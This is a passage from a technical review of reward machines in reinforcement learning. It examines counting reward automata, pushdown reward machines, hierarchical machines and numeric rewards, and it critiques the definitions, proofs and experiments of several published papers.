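| C | 1 | −1 | ⟨u1, 0⟩ | 0 |
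| any or none | 0 | 0 | terminal | 1 |

The transition on the third C completes the task but gives no reward, because the machine tests the counter for zero before that transition updates it. The counter is still 1 then, and a zero test gives the same result for 1 as for 2. The reward comes from one further transition. If that transition is silent, the agent receives the reward within the same environment step. The update rule that Bester and colleagues use in training makes exactly one transition per environment step, so the reward arrives one step late, or not at all if the episode ends at the third C.

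Adding one state removes the delay. The first A moves the machine to the new state and leaves the counter at zero. Each later A adds 1, so the counter reaches N − 1. After the B, each C subtracts 1 if the counter is above zero. If the counter is already at zero, that C must be the last one, and the machine gives the reward immediately. For N = 3, the counter reaches 2, the first two Cs bring it back to zero, and the third triggers the reward.

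The drawn machine also accepts some sequences that the task description excludes. In u0 it ignores every label that contains neither A nor B, including a C that comes too early, so the sequence C, A, B, C earns the reward. To enforce the order, a designer has to add a transition from u0 to a failure state for an early C.

### Comparing a count with a threshold

A zero test can also compare a count with a fixed number M. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) dispute that a CRA can do this concisely, and propose a rival kind of reward machine that stores values in variables. In their test task, the agent observes A a total of N times and then B. It must go to C next if N is less than M, and to D otherwise. They measure the size of a specification in branches, which are states or counters that each stand for a different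 value of N. They conclude that a CRA needs a number of branches proportional to M. They argue that a transition can only test whether a counter is zero, so the machine would need M separate counters to record how far the count has got.

But the published definition lets a transition add any constant, which allows a much smaller machine. The first A adds M − 1 to the counter. Each later A subtracts 1 until the counter reaches zero, where it stays. After N As, the counter holds M − N, or zero if N is at least M. When B arrives, the machine moves to a state that waits for C if the counter is non-zero, or to one that waits for D if it is zero. With M = 3, the counter is 2 after the first A, 1 after the second and 0 from the third onwards.

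For every M, this machine has four working states and one counter, and only the constant on one transition changes. So the claim of linear growth is wrong under Bester and colleagues' definition. Donnelly and colleagues use the same freedom in another experiment, where their CRA adds an observed value to its counter in a single transition.

Even if counters could change only by 1, the number of states need not grow linearly with M. For M = 100, a chain of ten states can add 1 for each of the first ten As, and a loop of nine states can then subtract 1 once every nine As. The counter returns to zero after 10 + 10 × 9 = 100 As, so the machine counts them with 19 states.

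The countdown can also test for exactly M occurrences of A if the designer adds a state that the machine enters when another A arrives with the counter already at zero. If the task needs N again later, a second counter can count up at the same time. The designer must know M in advance. If the agent instead reads a number from the environment during the episode, a CRA needs a separate label and transition for each possible number, which gives the variables of Donnelly and colleagues an advantage.

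### Training on every counter value

Bester and colleagues train the agent on the product, whose states ⟨s,u,c⟩ combine an environment state s with a configuration ⟨u,c⟩. They cap every counter at Γ, the horizon times the largest increment, so each counter has Γ + 1 possible values.

Their algorithm, counterfactual Q-learning (CQL), extends the counterfactual training for reward machines (CRM) from machine states to whole configurations. After the agent takes action a in s and arrives in s′, CQL computes the next configuration and the reward for every pair of a working state ū and a combination of counter values c̄. It then updates each estimate q(s,ū,c̄,a) by the same rule as CRM.

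Suppose the agent in the A-B-C task steps onto the C cell before it has seen any A. In its actual configuration ⟨u0,0⟩, the step achieves nothing. CQL also computes that the same step would have lowered the counter to 0 in ⟨u1,1⟩ and to 1 in ⟨u1,2⟩. Since ⟨u1,0⟩ gives a reward on any label, the agent learns from every step that this configuration is valuable. Visits to C then propagate this value to ⟨u1,1⟩, ⟨u1,2⟩ and so on, long before the agent first completes the task.

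The published pseudocode for the tabular version of the algorithm loops over counter values from 1 to Γ, but the loop should start at 0. Starting at 1 skips the only configuration of the A-B-C machine that gives a reward, so all estimates would stay at their initial value of zero. The pseudocode for the neural-network version has the correct range.

A machine with |U| working states and k counters capped at Γ needs |U| × (Γ + 1)ᵏ updates per environment step. With three working states and two counters capped at 50, that is 3 × 51² = 7,803 updates, compared with one for plain Q-learning. Over 100,000 training steps, the total is about 780 million. A third counter with the same cap would raise the number per step to 397,953.

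The formula for the cap can make CQL perform many more updates than necessary. In the threshold machine with M = 50, the counter never exceeds 49. But the largest increment is also 49, so with a horizon of 100 the cap is 4,900. CQL would make 4 × 4,901 = 19,604 updates per step, while a cap of 49 set by hand would need only 200. As a more general remedy, Bester and colleagues suggest looping only over counter values that have already occurred in training. If an office robot never has more than three letters and three coffees, its two counters take at most 16 combinations of values, so three states need at most 48 updates per step. Skipping configurations that never occur does not change the agent's behaviour.

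Bester and colleagues prove that CQL with tables converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as Q-learning. The proof assumes that the chance of moving from s to s′ depends on the action but not on the machine's configuration. Their own letter grid violates this assumption, because the agent sees only its position and the letter there. Suppose the number of As the agent sees before the cell changes to B is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. When the agent returns to the cell, it has changed to B with probability 1/3 after one A, 1/2 after two and 1 after three. CQL also uses a visit made after one A to update its values for counts of two and three, so it blends these probabilities. This does no harm here, because the agent should return to the cell anyway, but it could mislead an agent whose best action depends on the count.

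### What the experiments measured

In a July 2024 thesis, Bester and colleagues compared the CRA with a single reward machine that covers all values of N, which the 2023 experiment on the letter grid had not done. They gave CRM this machine, which had one state for each configuration of the CRA. N was 1, 2 or 3, the agent received a reward of 1 for completing the A-B-C task, and each of the 100 runs lasted 100,000 steps. CQL and CRM produced nearly identical learning curves, both far above that of plain Q-learning.

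This confirms that the CRA's advantage in 2023 came from training on all values of N together. The thesis also proves that the two methods are equally sample-efficient when episodes have a maximum length.

The second experiment uses the office task with mail and coffee, which the agent fails if it breaks a decoration or gets the number of coffees wrong. In the 2023 paper, Bester and colleagues reported that CQL learned this task significantly faster than CRM, based on five trials. The thesis used one to three items of mail and 100 runs, and the two methods again performed almost identically, while plain Q-learning rarely completed the task. The later result is more credible because it comes from many more runs and agrees with the proof.

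According to the thesis, the reward machine equivalent to a CRA has |U ∪ F| × (Γ + 1)ᵏ states. The office machine has three working states and two counters, so its equivalent has 48 working states for a limit of three items and 7,803 for a limit of fifty. The smallest equivalent machine has fewer states. While the robot is collecting mail, for example, the coffee counter is always zero, so this stage needs only Γ + 1 states. But the number of states still grows quadratically with the limit, because a robot that is making coffee has to keep track of both counts.

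Bester and colleagues also measured the complexity of the programs that build the two kinds of machine by counting the independent paths through the code. The count was much higher for the reward machines. A general unfolding program avoids the work of writing these more complex programs, and one of the proofs in the thesis describes how to construct it.

Two additions to CQL gave mixed results. The first was reward shaping, which gives the agent extra rewards for progress without changing which policies are optimal. When Bester and colleagues derived these rewards from the CRA, the agent learned the letter and office tasks faster. When they applied an existing shaping method to the large reward machine, the agent failed to learn the tasks. The advantage comes from the shaping formula, since a designer could assign the same extra rewards to the states of the reward machine. The second addition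 was a hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each possible move between configurations. It gave the best results in the office task but settled on inferior policies in the letter task, because each policy is trained to finish its own move quickly, regardless of what comes afterwards.

For a task with continuous movement, Bester and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network that takes the counter values as numeric inputs. A puck had to stay close to three moving targets in turn, for the same number of steps each, while avoiding a pursuer. Three counters held the number of steps still required. With frequent rewards, their method performed about as well after 100,000 environment steps as CRM did after 400,000. However, their method also made four times as many training updates per environment step, which alone could explain the difference.

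In the last experiment, the language model ChatGPT wrote the automaton. The task was to collect exactly one item of mail and deliver it without breaking a decoration. ChatGPT first had to express the task as a formal language and then describe an automaton for it. It produced a correct finite automaton with four states, one of them for failure. Over ten trials CQL and CRM performed similarly, as expected, because the task is regular and the machine never uses a counter. The experiment therefore does not show whether a language model can write a CRA that needs its counters.

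### What counters can express

In the abstract of the 2023 paper, Bester and colleagues describe CRAs as "capable of modelling any reward function expressible as a formal language". This claim is too broad, because a formal language is any set of label sequences, and there are uncountably many such sets but only countably many CRAs. In the thesis they narrow the claim to decidable languages, for which an algorithm can always determine whether a sequence belongs to the language. This restriction suits rewards, because a reward machine has to produce a number at every step, so each computation must end.

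The narrower claim rests on a classical result that two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine, and so any computer program. The same result implies that no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine with two counters can ever give its reward. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) points out that the result assumes unlimited computation time.

Suppose a robot passes through a series of doors, each on the left or on the right, and the machine has to store the route. It can do this with a binary number, putting a 1 in front so that initial zeros are not lost. For each new door, it doubles the number and then adds 0 or 1. A transition can only add constants, so the machine has to double in a loop, subtracting 1 from one counter and adding 2 to another until the first reaches zero. For the twentieth door, this takes between half a million and a million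 silent transitions within a single environment step.

The training setup of Bester and colleagues does not allow this. Their algorithm makes one transition per environment step and never makes a silent one. Their cap on the counters is also far too low for such a machine: it is 40 for a horizon of 20 and a largest increment of 2, while the stored route is a number above one million. Once the counters have a cap, a CRA can express only what a finite reward machine can. Their definition also does not specify when the machine should make a silent transition instead of reading a label, or how to combine the rewards if several transitions give rewards within one step.

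A CRA with unlimited counters and no silent transitions, which theorists call a real-time machine, lies between these two extremes. Its memory grows too slowly for some tasks. If each transition changes a counter by at most 1, after n steps a counter holds one of n + 1 values, and k counters have at most (n + 1)ᵏ combinations. Two counters have at most 21² = 441 combinations after 20 steps, but there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible routes through 20 doors.

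Suppose the robot must now return through the same doors in reverse order. If two different routes led to the same configuration, the machine would reward the same return journey for both, which would be wrong for one of them. Every route therefore needs its own configuration. With two counters, the machine would need at least 2,378 states for 20 doors, and more for longer routes. Adding counters only increases the length of route the machine can handle. With ten counters and 1,000 states, it has too few configurations from 72 doors onwards. Larger constants do not remove the limit either, because changes of up to d give k counters at most (dn + 1)ᵏ combinations of values after n doors, and the number of routes, 2ⁿ, eventually exceeds that as well.

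The same count shows that silent transitions solve the problem only by adding many steps. A machine with 100 states and two counters that change by at most 1 must take more than 100,000 transitions to give every route through 40 doors its own configuration. *Bounded Counter Languages* (2012) gives a much faster two-counter method for checking mirrored sequences, with the number of steps growing only like n²/log n. But that method has to reread the input, and a reward machine reads each label only once, as the event happens.

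Real-time counters can handle tasks that compare totals. According to *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018), they can recognise n As followed by n Bs, and n As followed by n Bs and then n Cs, but not palindromes, which read the same in both directions. Palindromes rank as simpler than the three-letter sequence in the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of formal languages. A machine can recognise palindromes by storing events in order on a single stack, but no number of real-time counters is enough.

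## Remembering order with a stack

A stack stores symbols in a pile. A machine can add a symbol to the top (push), read the top symbol, or remove it (pop), but it can reach a lower symbol only after removing everything above it. Symbols therefore come out in the reverse of the order they went in, which is the order a robot needs to retrace its steps. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds one stack to a reward machine and calls the result a pushdown reward machine (pdRM).

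### States, labels and the top symbol

Like an ordinary reward machine, a pdRM has a finite set U of working states, an initial state u0 and a set F of terminal states. It also has a finite set Γ of stack symbols, including a symbol Z that marks the bottom of the stack. Its configuration is a pair ⟨u,ζ⟩, where u is the state and ζ is the string on the stack, with the top symbol first. The transition function has the form

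δᵤ: U × (Σ ∪ {ε}) × (Γ ∪ {ε}) → (U ∪ F) × Γ*,

where Σ is the set of labels and Γ* is the set of all finite strings of stack symbols. It takes the state, the label and the top symbol, and returns the next state and a string that replaces the top symbol. Replacing z with az pushes a, and replacing z with the empty string pops it. The reward function takes the same three inputs and returns a number.

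A transition with ε in place of the label is silent. For any state and top symbol, a pdRM either moves silently or reads a label, never both, so it is clear when silent transitions happen. The definition of counting reward automata (CRAs) does not specify this. An earlier version of the article adds that the machine completes all available silent transitions before the next label arrives. In the product, the agent receives only the reward of the transition that reads the label, so a designer should not attach rewards to silent transitions.

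### Retracing a route through a maze

In the main example, an agent in a grid maze has to find a treasure and then retrace its route back to its starting point. Every label contains the direction of the move, along with t when the agent reaches the treasure and x when it reaches the starting point.

In u0, the agent searches and the machine pushes each move onto the stack. When the label contains t, the machine pushes the last move and switches to u1. In u1, each move has to be the opposite of the direction on top of the stack. If it is, the machine pops the symbol and gives a reward of 0, or gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode if the label also contains x. Any other move ends the episode with a reward of −1.

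Suppose the treasure is two cells up and one cell to the right of the starting point.

| Label | State afterwards | Stack afterwards, top first | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | u0 | Z | |
| up | u0 | up, Z | 0 |
| up | u0 | up, up, Z | 0 |
| right, t | u1 | right, up, up, Z | 0 |
| left | u1 | up, up, Z | 0 |
| down | u1 | up, Z | 0 |
| down, x | terminal | Z | 1 |

Two working states are enough for a route of any length.

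The published machine needs two repairs to match the description in every maze. The labelling function outputs the chosen direction even if a wall stops the agent. If the agent bumps into a wall above it, the machine pushes "up" onto the stack although the agent hasn't moved. On the way back, the agent has to choose "down" in that cell, which takes it off its route unless there is also a wall below. The labelling function should output a direction only when the agent changes cells.

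The other problem arises if the agent passes through the starting point again while it is still searching, because the machine has no transition for that label. If the designer adds one that pushes the move as usual, the machine gives the reward too early, when the agent passes through the starting point on its way back and moves are still on the stack. The designer can prevent this by pushing the first move as a special symbol and giving the reward only when the machine pops that symbol.

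### Tasks that fit a stack

A stack suits tasks in which the agent finishes things in the reverse of the order it started them. Suppose a robot opens boxes that may contain other boxes, and must close each one with a lid of the right colour. It has to close the innermost box first. The machine pushes the colour of each box the robot opens and pops it when the robot fits the matching lid. If all the lids are alike, the machine only needs to track how many boxes are open, so a counter is enough.

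A stack can also handle "deliver as many coffees as you collected letters", with the two kinds of event in any order. When Z is on top, the machine pushes a symbol for whichever event arrives. When a letter symbol is on top, another letter pushes one more and a coffee pops one. When a coffee symbol is on top, the roles are reversed. At the finish event, the machine gives a reward of 1 if Z is on top. The counter version needs a second working state to store whether letters or coffees are ahead, but here the stack symbols record this.

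A single stack cannot track two independent counts that cross. Suppose a robot collects some letters and then some parcels, and must then deliver as many letters as it collected, followed by as many parcels as it collected. When the deliveries begin, the parcel symbols lie on top of the letter symbols, so the machine cannot check the letters without discarding its record of the parcels. If the robot delivers the parcels first, one stack is enough. Two counters handle both delivery orders without silent transitions.

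A stack also fails if the agent must repeat a route in its original order, because the first move is at the bottom of the stack. The machine also needs a signal to switch from pushing to popping, which the treasure provides in the maze. If the agent could turn round anywhere without such a signal, the task would need a nondeterministic machine. pdRMs therefore cover the deterministic context-free languages, a smaller class than the context-free languages that Alechina and Logan mention in their slides.

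A stack is also a poor fit for tasks that run in parallel. In *Solving Scaleable POMDP Mazes with Parallel Temporally Extended Task Sequences*, Edmondson and Petrick (2026) built a search-and-rescue maze in which each key opens one cupboard, each cupboard holds one keycard, and each keycard opens one door. The agent can have many such sequences under way and may return to any of them, but a stack would give it access only to the one it started last.

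### Machines that call other machines

A bounded stack is enough for some nested tasks. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022) let one reward machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. In their grid world, making a book requires paper and leather, in either order, before a final step. The book machine calls separate machines for paper and leather. While a called machine runs, a call stack stores where the calling machine must resume.

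Furelos-Blanco and colleagues do not allow a machine to call itself, directly or through other machines. Each machine can therefore appear on the call stack at most once, so the stack never holds more calls than there are machines. Because each call also comes from a finite list, the whole hierarchy has finitely many configurations and can only express regular tasks. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent single reward machine.

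The size of that single machine can grow exponentially with the height of the hierarchy, which is the greatest depth of nested calls. Suppose the lowest machine finishes after two visits to a room, and each machine above it calls the one below twice. A hierarchy of height 10 has 20 working states, two for each level. It finishes after 2¹⁰ = 1,024 visits, so the equivalent single machine needs 1,024 working states.

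The shorter form also helps when a program infers the machine from examples of successful and failed episodes. For the task of filling a bucket and then milking a cow, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' method took 1.5 seconds on average to learn a hierarchy that reused the bucket machine. It took 3.2 seconds to learn the equivalent single machine, and three other methods took between 17 and 348 seconds. In a separate experiment with handwritten machines, agents also converged faster with the hierarchy than with the single machine.

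If a machine could call itself, it could have any number of unfinished calls at once. The box robot needs this recursion because its procedure for a box includes running the same procedure on any box inside. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows recursion by letting whole decision processes call one another, and gives context-free reward machines as an application.

### Translating a counter into a stack

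A stack with a single symbol besides the bottom marker is a counter. In an appendix to the earlier version, Varricchione and colleagues use this to translate any CRA with one counter into a pdRM, writing # for the bottom marker and □ for each unit of the count.

| Counter | Stack |
|---|---|
| The value is 3 | □□□# |
| The zero test finds zero | # is on top |
| The zero test finds a non-zero value | □ is on top |
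| Add m | Push m copies of □ |
| Subtract m | Pop □ up to m times, but never pop # |

In the A-B-C task, three As change the stack from # to □□□#. The B changes the state and leaves the stack unchanged. Each C pops one □, and once # is on top, the next transition gives the reward.

Adding m takes one transition, because a pdRM can push a whole string at once. Subtracting m is slower, because each transition pops at most one symbol. The published construction reads the label without popping anything, then passes through m helper states, popping one □ on the silent transition out of each. If the machine pops the first □ while reading the label, it needs only m − 1 helper states.

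The construction also places the reward on the last silent transition, where the product does not count it. A designer who follows the construction should move the reward to the transition that reads the label.

A stack cannot in general be translated into a single counter, because one counter cannot store the order of different symbols. Two counters can simulate any stack, but only by using silent transitions, and they may need very many of them.

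### Full-stack and top-k policies

The machine itself reads only the top symbol, but the product that the agent trains on contains the whole stack. A full-stack policy chooses an action from the environment state, the machine state and everything on the stack. A top-k policy sees the environment state, the machine state and only the top k symbols. (In the published article, Varricchione and colleagues call these "policies" and "k-policies".)

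A top-1 policy is enough for the maze. During the search, the best move is towards the treasure, and on the way back, the top symbol determines the next move. In other tasks, hiding the rest of the stack can make the policy less efficient. Varricchione and colleagues describe a robot with a list of rooms to clean, each of which needs different supplies from a storeroom. A robot that sees the whole list can fetch everything in one trip, while one that sees only the next room has to keep returning to the storeroom.

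They measured such a loss in a task about paint stains. At the start of each episode, the machine pushes between one and five paint symbols. The agent can request one to five units of soap at a time, and a request for i units carries a penalty of i/(i+1). One large request is penalized less than several small ones. For example, the penalty for three units is 0.75 if the agent requests them together and 1.50 if it requests them separately. The best choice is to make one request for exactly as many units as there are stains.

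Varricchione and colleagues trained five agents for 500 episodes each. The first saw only the top symbol of the stack, the second saw the top two, and so on up to five. Agents that saw more symbols did better, and only the agent that saw all five reached the optimum. The possible gain can be calculated if surplus soap does no harm. An agent that sees one symbol should then always request five units, at an average cost of 0.83 over the five possible numbers of stains. With two, three, four and five visible symbols, the lowest average cost is 0.77, 0.73, 0.72 and 0.71. More than half of the improvement comes from the second symbol.

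Varricchione and colleagues propose a way to check in advance whether a top-k policy performs worse than a full-stack policy. They compute each product state's value (the best expected return from it) and its optimal actions, then group the product states that have the same environment state, machine state and top k stack symbols. If the states within each group all have the same value and the same optimal actions, the best top-k policy is as good as the best full-stack policy.

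The condition on values is stricter than necessary, and the maze does not meet it. Suppose the agent is on its way back and reaches a certain cell with "up" on top of the stack. It may have two moves left to undo, or four if it came by a longer route. It should go down in both cases, but with γ = 0.9 the value is 0.9 with two moves left and about 0.73 with four. Varricchione and colleagues write that their approach shows top-1 policies to be optimal in the maze. Their conclusion is right, but it follows from the optimal actions alone, and their proof uses only those. A designer can therefore ignore the values and check whether the members of each group share at least one optimal action.

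With an unlimited stack there are infinitely many product states to compare, so Varricchione and colleagues limit the stack to the height it can reach within one episode. Even then, comparing the states can take far more computation than training a top-k policy, because the comparison has to cover the full stack contents, which the policy doesn't use. For many tasks, it is more practical to ask whether any symbol below the top k could change the best next action.

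### The number of possible stacks

Let n be the number of steps in an episode, m the largest number of symbols that one transition can add, and e the largest number of silent transitions that push symbols between two labels. The stack then holds at most h = nm(e + 1) symbols, and the number of possible contents is at most

1 + |Γ| + |Γ|² + … + |Γ|ʰ.

With two or more symbols, the number of possible stack contents grows exponentially with episode length. With one symbol, it is only h + 1, as for a counter. A top-k policy distinguishes at most 1 + |Γ| + … + |Γ|ᵏ views, regardless of episode length.

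The maze machine pushes one of four directions at each step and has no silent transitions. The numbers below exclude the bottom marker.

| Longest route | Contents with one symbol | Contents with four symbols | Top-1 views | Top-2 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1,365 | 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,398,101 | 5 | 21 |
| 20 | 21 | about 1.5 × 10¹² | 5 | 21 |

On a 20 × 20 grid with two working states and four actions, a top-1 policy needs a table of 400 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 16,000 action values, while a full-stack policy needs a separate set for every possible route.

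Adding counters does not prevent this growth. Varricchione and colleagues prove this for the marked palindrome, a string of 0s and 1s followed by a marker x and the same string in reverse. The task is equivalent to returning through a series of left and right doors in reverse order. Each route needs its own configuration, so the number of configurations doubles with each door and passes one million at 20 doors, however many counters the CRA has.

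A full-stack policy for the same task must also distinguish over a million stacks. The saving appears only when the agent sees the top symbol alone, which leaves three possible views: left, right or empty. Varricchione and colleagues compare this restricted view with CRA policies that use every counter value, but a designer could also restrict what a CRA agent sees. In the A-B-C task, an agent that sees only the result of the zero test has the same information as one that sees the top of the stack. The stack has a clearer advantage in the door task, because the next door is always on top, whereas a counter machine has to extract it from a large number.

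### Counterfactual training and the letter grid

Varricchione and colleagues also extend counterfactual training (CRM) to stacks and call the result CpRM. After each environment step, CpRM updates the estimates for every pairing of a machine state with a stack seen so far in training. With two working states and 1,000 recorded stacks, it makes 2,000 updates per step.

The first experiment uses the A-B-C task on the letter grid of Bester and colleagues. After each A, the cell changes to B with probability 1/2. Varricchione and colleagues trained six agents. Four used a pdRM, each combining a top-1 or full-stack policy with plain Q-learning or CpRM. The other two used a CRA, one with plain Q-learning and one with counterfactual Q-learning (CQL). In all their experiments, Varricchione and colleagues paused training at regular intervals to run ten test episodes and plotted the median reward.

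The two CpRM agents learned fastest. The top-1 agent with plain Q-learning made only one update per step, yet it converged about as fast as the CRA agent with CQL. The full-stack agent and the CRA agent with plain Q-learning improved only towards the end of training.

The stack in this task works as a counter, so the experiment provides little evidence about how stacks and counters differ. It does show the benefit of hiding the exact count. An agent that has seen B only needs to know whether any Cs remain, so it learns what to do once instead of relearning it for every count. None of the six agents used a CRA with a view limited to the zero test, which would have separated the effect of the view from that of the machine.

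### Mazes and the cost of a base-4 number

In the maze experiment, Varricchione and colleagues trained the same six kinds of agent on grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. They ended an episode when it reached a maximum number of steps or a wall-clock time limit.

| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pdRM, top-1, Q-learning | learned | learned | learned |
| pdRM, full stack, Q-learning | learned | failed | failed |
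| pdRM, top-1 or full stack, CpRM | conflicting reports | failed | failed |
| CRA, Q-learning | learned | failed | failed |
| CRA, CQL | failed | failed | failed |

According to a figure caption in the article, CpRM succeeded on the smallest maze, but according to the main text, the time limit cut its training episodes short. Either way, CpRM is slow because a wandering agent produces new routes in almost every episode, and CpRM adds each new stack to the list that it goes through at every step.

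The CRA stores the route as a number in base 4. Up, down, left and right have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and at step i the machine adds 4ⁱ times the direction's value by repeatedly adding 4. A move to the right at step 20 adds 3 × 4²⁰, which takes about 8 × 10¹¹ additions within one environment step. Varricchione and colleagues say the CRA agents failed on the larger mazes because these additions used up the time limit.

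This part of the result depends on the encoding. A CRA transition can add any constant, and episodes have a maximum length, so a designer can use one machine state for each position in the route and add 3 × 4²⁰ in a single transition. On the return journey, the machine subtracts the value of each move as the agent undoes it, starting with the last. A second counter does the same with 3 minus the value of each direction. Both counters end at zero if the agent retraces its route exactly. After a wrong move, one of them keeps a remainder too large for the later subtractions to remove, even though counters cannot fall below zero. For routes of up to n moves, this machine needs about 2n working states and one transition per move, plus a final zero test. Unlike the pdRM, it detects a wrong move only at the end of the return journey.

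A faster encoding would probably not have let the CRA agent learn the larger mazes, because its counters would still take a different combination of values for every route. The full-stack pdRM agent has the same difficulty. It also failed on the 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes, even though its machine makes only one transition per step, which takes little computation. The experiment is strong evidence for the top-1 view, but weaker evidence that stacks are better than counters in general.

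A harder version of the maze has several treasures. The agent first finds a safe location, then fetches the treasures one at a time, returning to the safe location each time by the reverse of its route. Finally, it retraces its original route to the entrance. The moves between the entrance and the safe location stay at the bottom of the stack while the machine pushes and pops the moves of each treasure trip above them. Varricchione and colleagues trained only the two pdRM agents with plain Q-learning, on mazes of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. The top-1 agent learned the task in both mazes, but the full-stack agent did not learn it in either.

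### Eight deliveries after training on four

In the delivery experiment, an agent on a 20 × 20 grid has to visit a sequence of locations, each of a given type, such as a clothing store. Several locations can have the same type. An event at the start of the episode determines the sequence, which is drawn at random from a fixed set. The stack holds the types still to visit.

Here an agent can benefit from seeing the top two symbols on the stack. If there are two clothing stores, an agent that knows where it must go afterwards can choose the store closer to that destination. To use this information efficiently, Varricchione and colleagues added a hierarchical method. Its upper level observes part or all of the stack and chooses the next subtask, and its lower level observes only the top symbol and learns to carry out each subtask.

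With eight deliveries in both training and testing, the CpRM agents learned fastest, followed by the hierarchical agents. The hierarchical agent with a top-2 view converged faster than the one with a top-1 view. With plain Q-learning, only the top-1 agent completed the task consistently, and the full-stack agent stayed at the lowest possible reward.

In the other version, Varricchione and colleagues trained the agents on four deliveries and tested them on eight, using only top-1 and top-2 policies. All the CpRM and hierarchical agents learned to complete the longer task consistently. The plain Q-learning agents improved but still could not do so by the end of training. A top-1 agent can transfer what it has learned because its view is the same with eight deliveries left as with four, whereas a full-stack agent would meet stacks that had never occurred in training. Seeing the second symbol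 no longer helped. Varricchione and colleagues suggest that the shorter training episodes gave the agents less chance to explore the larger number of views that a second symbol creates.

### Touching balls in reverse order of parity

The last experiment uses a continuous area with moving balls. The agent first touches eight balls, numbered 2 to 9, in any order. Each ball disappears when touched, and the machine pushes "even" or "odd" onto the stack according to the ball's number. The agent then has to empty the stack by touching ball 0 when "even" is on top and ball 1 when "odd" is on top.

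Varricchione and colleagues trained three agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for training neural-network policies. One agent used the pdRM with a top-1 view. The other two had no access to the machine, but one of them had long short-term memory (LSTM) units in its networks, which can carry information from earlier steps. PPO learns only from what its current policy does, so it cannot use CpRM's invented experiences. They tried to combine CpRM with a different algorithm but ran into the server's time limit.

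On a 17 × 17 map, the pdRM agent learned the task quickly. The agent with LSTM units improved, but its results still varied widely at the end of training. The agent with neither a pdRM nor LSTM units improved only late and remained worse. On a 20 × 20 map, only the pdRM agent succeeded, and it did so consistently from the 20th training episode. Edmondson and Petrick also found that PPO with LSTM units had trouble with long sequences of subtasks. After two million training steps, their agent completed fewer than 10% of mazes with just two rooms.

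The pdRM agent has a large advantage in this comparison because the machine's output always indicates which ball to touch next. The other agents must learn the rule from rewards and, in the second half of the task, act on eight parities they can no longer observe. An ordinary reward machine could have provided the same information. With four even and four odd balls, it would need 431 working states to store every possible sequence of parities, but its output to the agent could be just the next parity.

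## Storing numbers and data in registers, clocks and monitor variables

Counters and stacks record which events have happened. Other tasks depend on numbers that the agent measures, such as a distance, a battery level or the time. Suppose the mail robot can read its own battery level. A reward machine could use this number in three ways:

- It could set the size of a reward, for example by subtracting 0.01 at every step for each percentage point below full charge.
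- It could guard a transition, for example by moving from u0 to u1 at the mail room only if the level is above 20%.
- It could store the level when the robot collects the mail and compare it with a later reading, for example by paying for the delivery only if the robot has used at most ten points since.

Only storing the level adds memory, because a number that sets a reward or guards a transition is not needed after that step. Robots that collected the mail at 80% and at 70% have distinguishable histories, since a delivery at 65% completes the task only for the robot that collected it at 70%. If the battery shows whole percentages, 101 states can replace u1, one for each reading. Levina and colleagues unfold their bounded numeric variables this way. If the level can be any real number, the machine needs a register, a memory cell that holds the number for later use.

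### Rewards for getting closer

In *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024), Levina and colleagues use numbers to set the size of the reward. Their agent has to visit objects in a given order on a grid without obstacles. An ordinary reward machine that gives a reward only at the last object provides no guidance until the agent gets there by chance. They therefore add d, the number of steps to the next object, in two designs.

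The numeric–Boolean machine gives a small reward r for each step that lowers the distance d and a larger reward R on arrival. This requires no memory, because the labelling function takes the states before and after the step as input and can compare their distances. The numeric machine gives a reward of −d at every step.

In the numeric–Boolean machine, an agent may earn more by never arriving if r is too large. Suppose two objects of the required type stand in opposite corners of the grid and the agent may visit either. Every move then brings it closer to one of them, so every move before arrival pays r. An agent that arrives after T steps has the return

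g(T) = r(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻²) + γᵀ⁻¹R = r/(1 − γ) + γᵀ⁻¹ · [R − r/(1 − γ)].

The term r/(1 − γ) is the return from walking back and forth forever. If the bracket is positive, every extra step lowers the return, so the shortest path is best. If the bracket is negative, every extra step raises the return. The agent therefore prefers the shortest path when

r < R(1 − γ).

For R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit on r is 0.1. With r = 0.15, an agent next to an object gets a discounted return of 1 by entering it but 1.5 by walking back and forth forever.

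With only one object on the map, a step away from it gives no reward, and the step back gives r. An agent next to the object can enter at once and earn R, or step away and back first and earn γr + γ²R. Entering at once is better if r < R(1 − γ²)/γ, which is about 0.21 for the same values. The stricter limit of 0.1 is safe on any map, because no step before arrival can give more than r.

The numeric machine has no r to choose. Levina and colleagues prove that it makes the shortest path optimal when the agent has to visit only one object. But when the agent had to visit several objects in order, it settled on longer routes until the researchers raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 for two objects and to 100,000 for three.

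They leave the cause to future work, but the reward function may explain it. When the agent reaches the first object, d jumps to the distance to the second object. Suppose the second object is 20 steps from the first, γ is 0.9, and the agent stands next to the first object. The agent receives about 101 in discounted penalties if it visits both objects, but only about 15 if it walks back and forth beside the first object forever. A large final reward makes visiting both objects the better choice.

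In experiments on a 41 × 41 grid, both designs learned faster than ordinary reward machines with automatic reward shaping. Shaping preserves the optimal policies, so the designer does not have to check a condition such as r < R(1 − γ). Levina and colleagues preferred distances because the resulting rewards have a meaning in the environment.

### Registers that grade a completed task

An early design with registers also uses them mainly to set the size of the reward. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) presents SPECTRL, which compiles a task description into a machine called a task monitor. Descriptions combine four constructs: achieve a condition, ensure a condition throughout, do one task after another, and do either of two tasks. In the paper's main example, a robot must reach point q and then point p while avoiding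 an obstacle and keeping some fuel.

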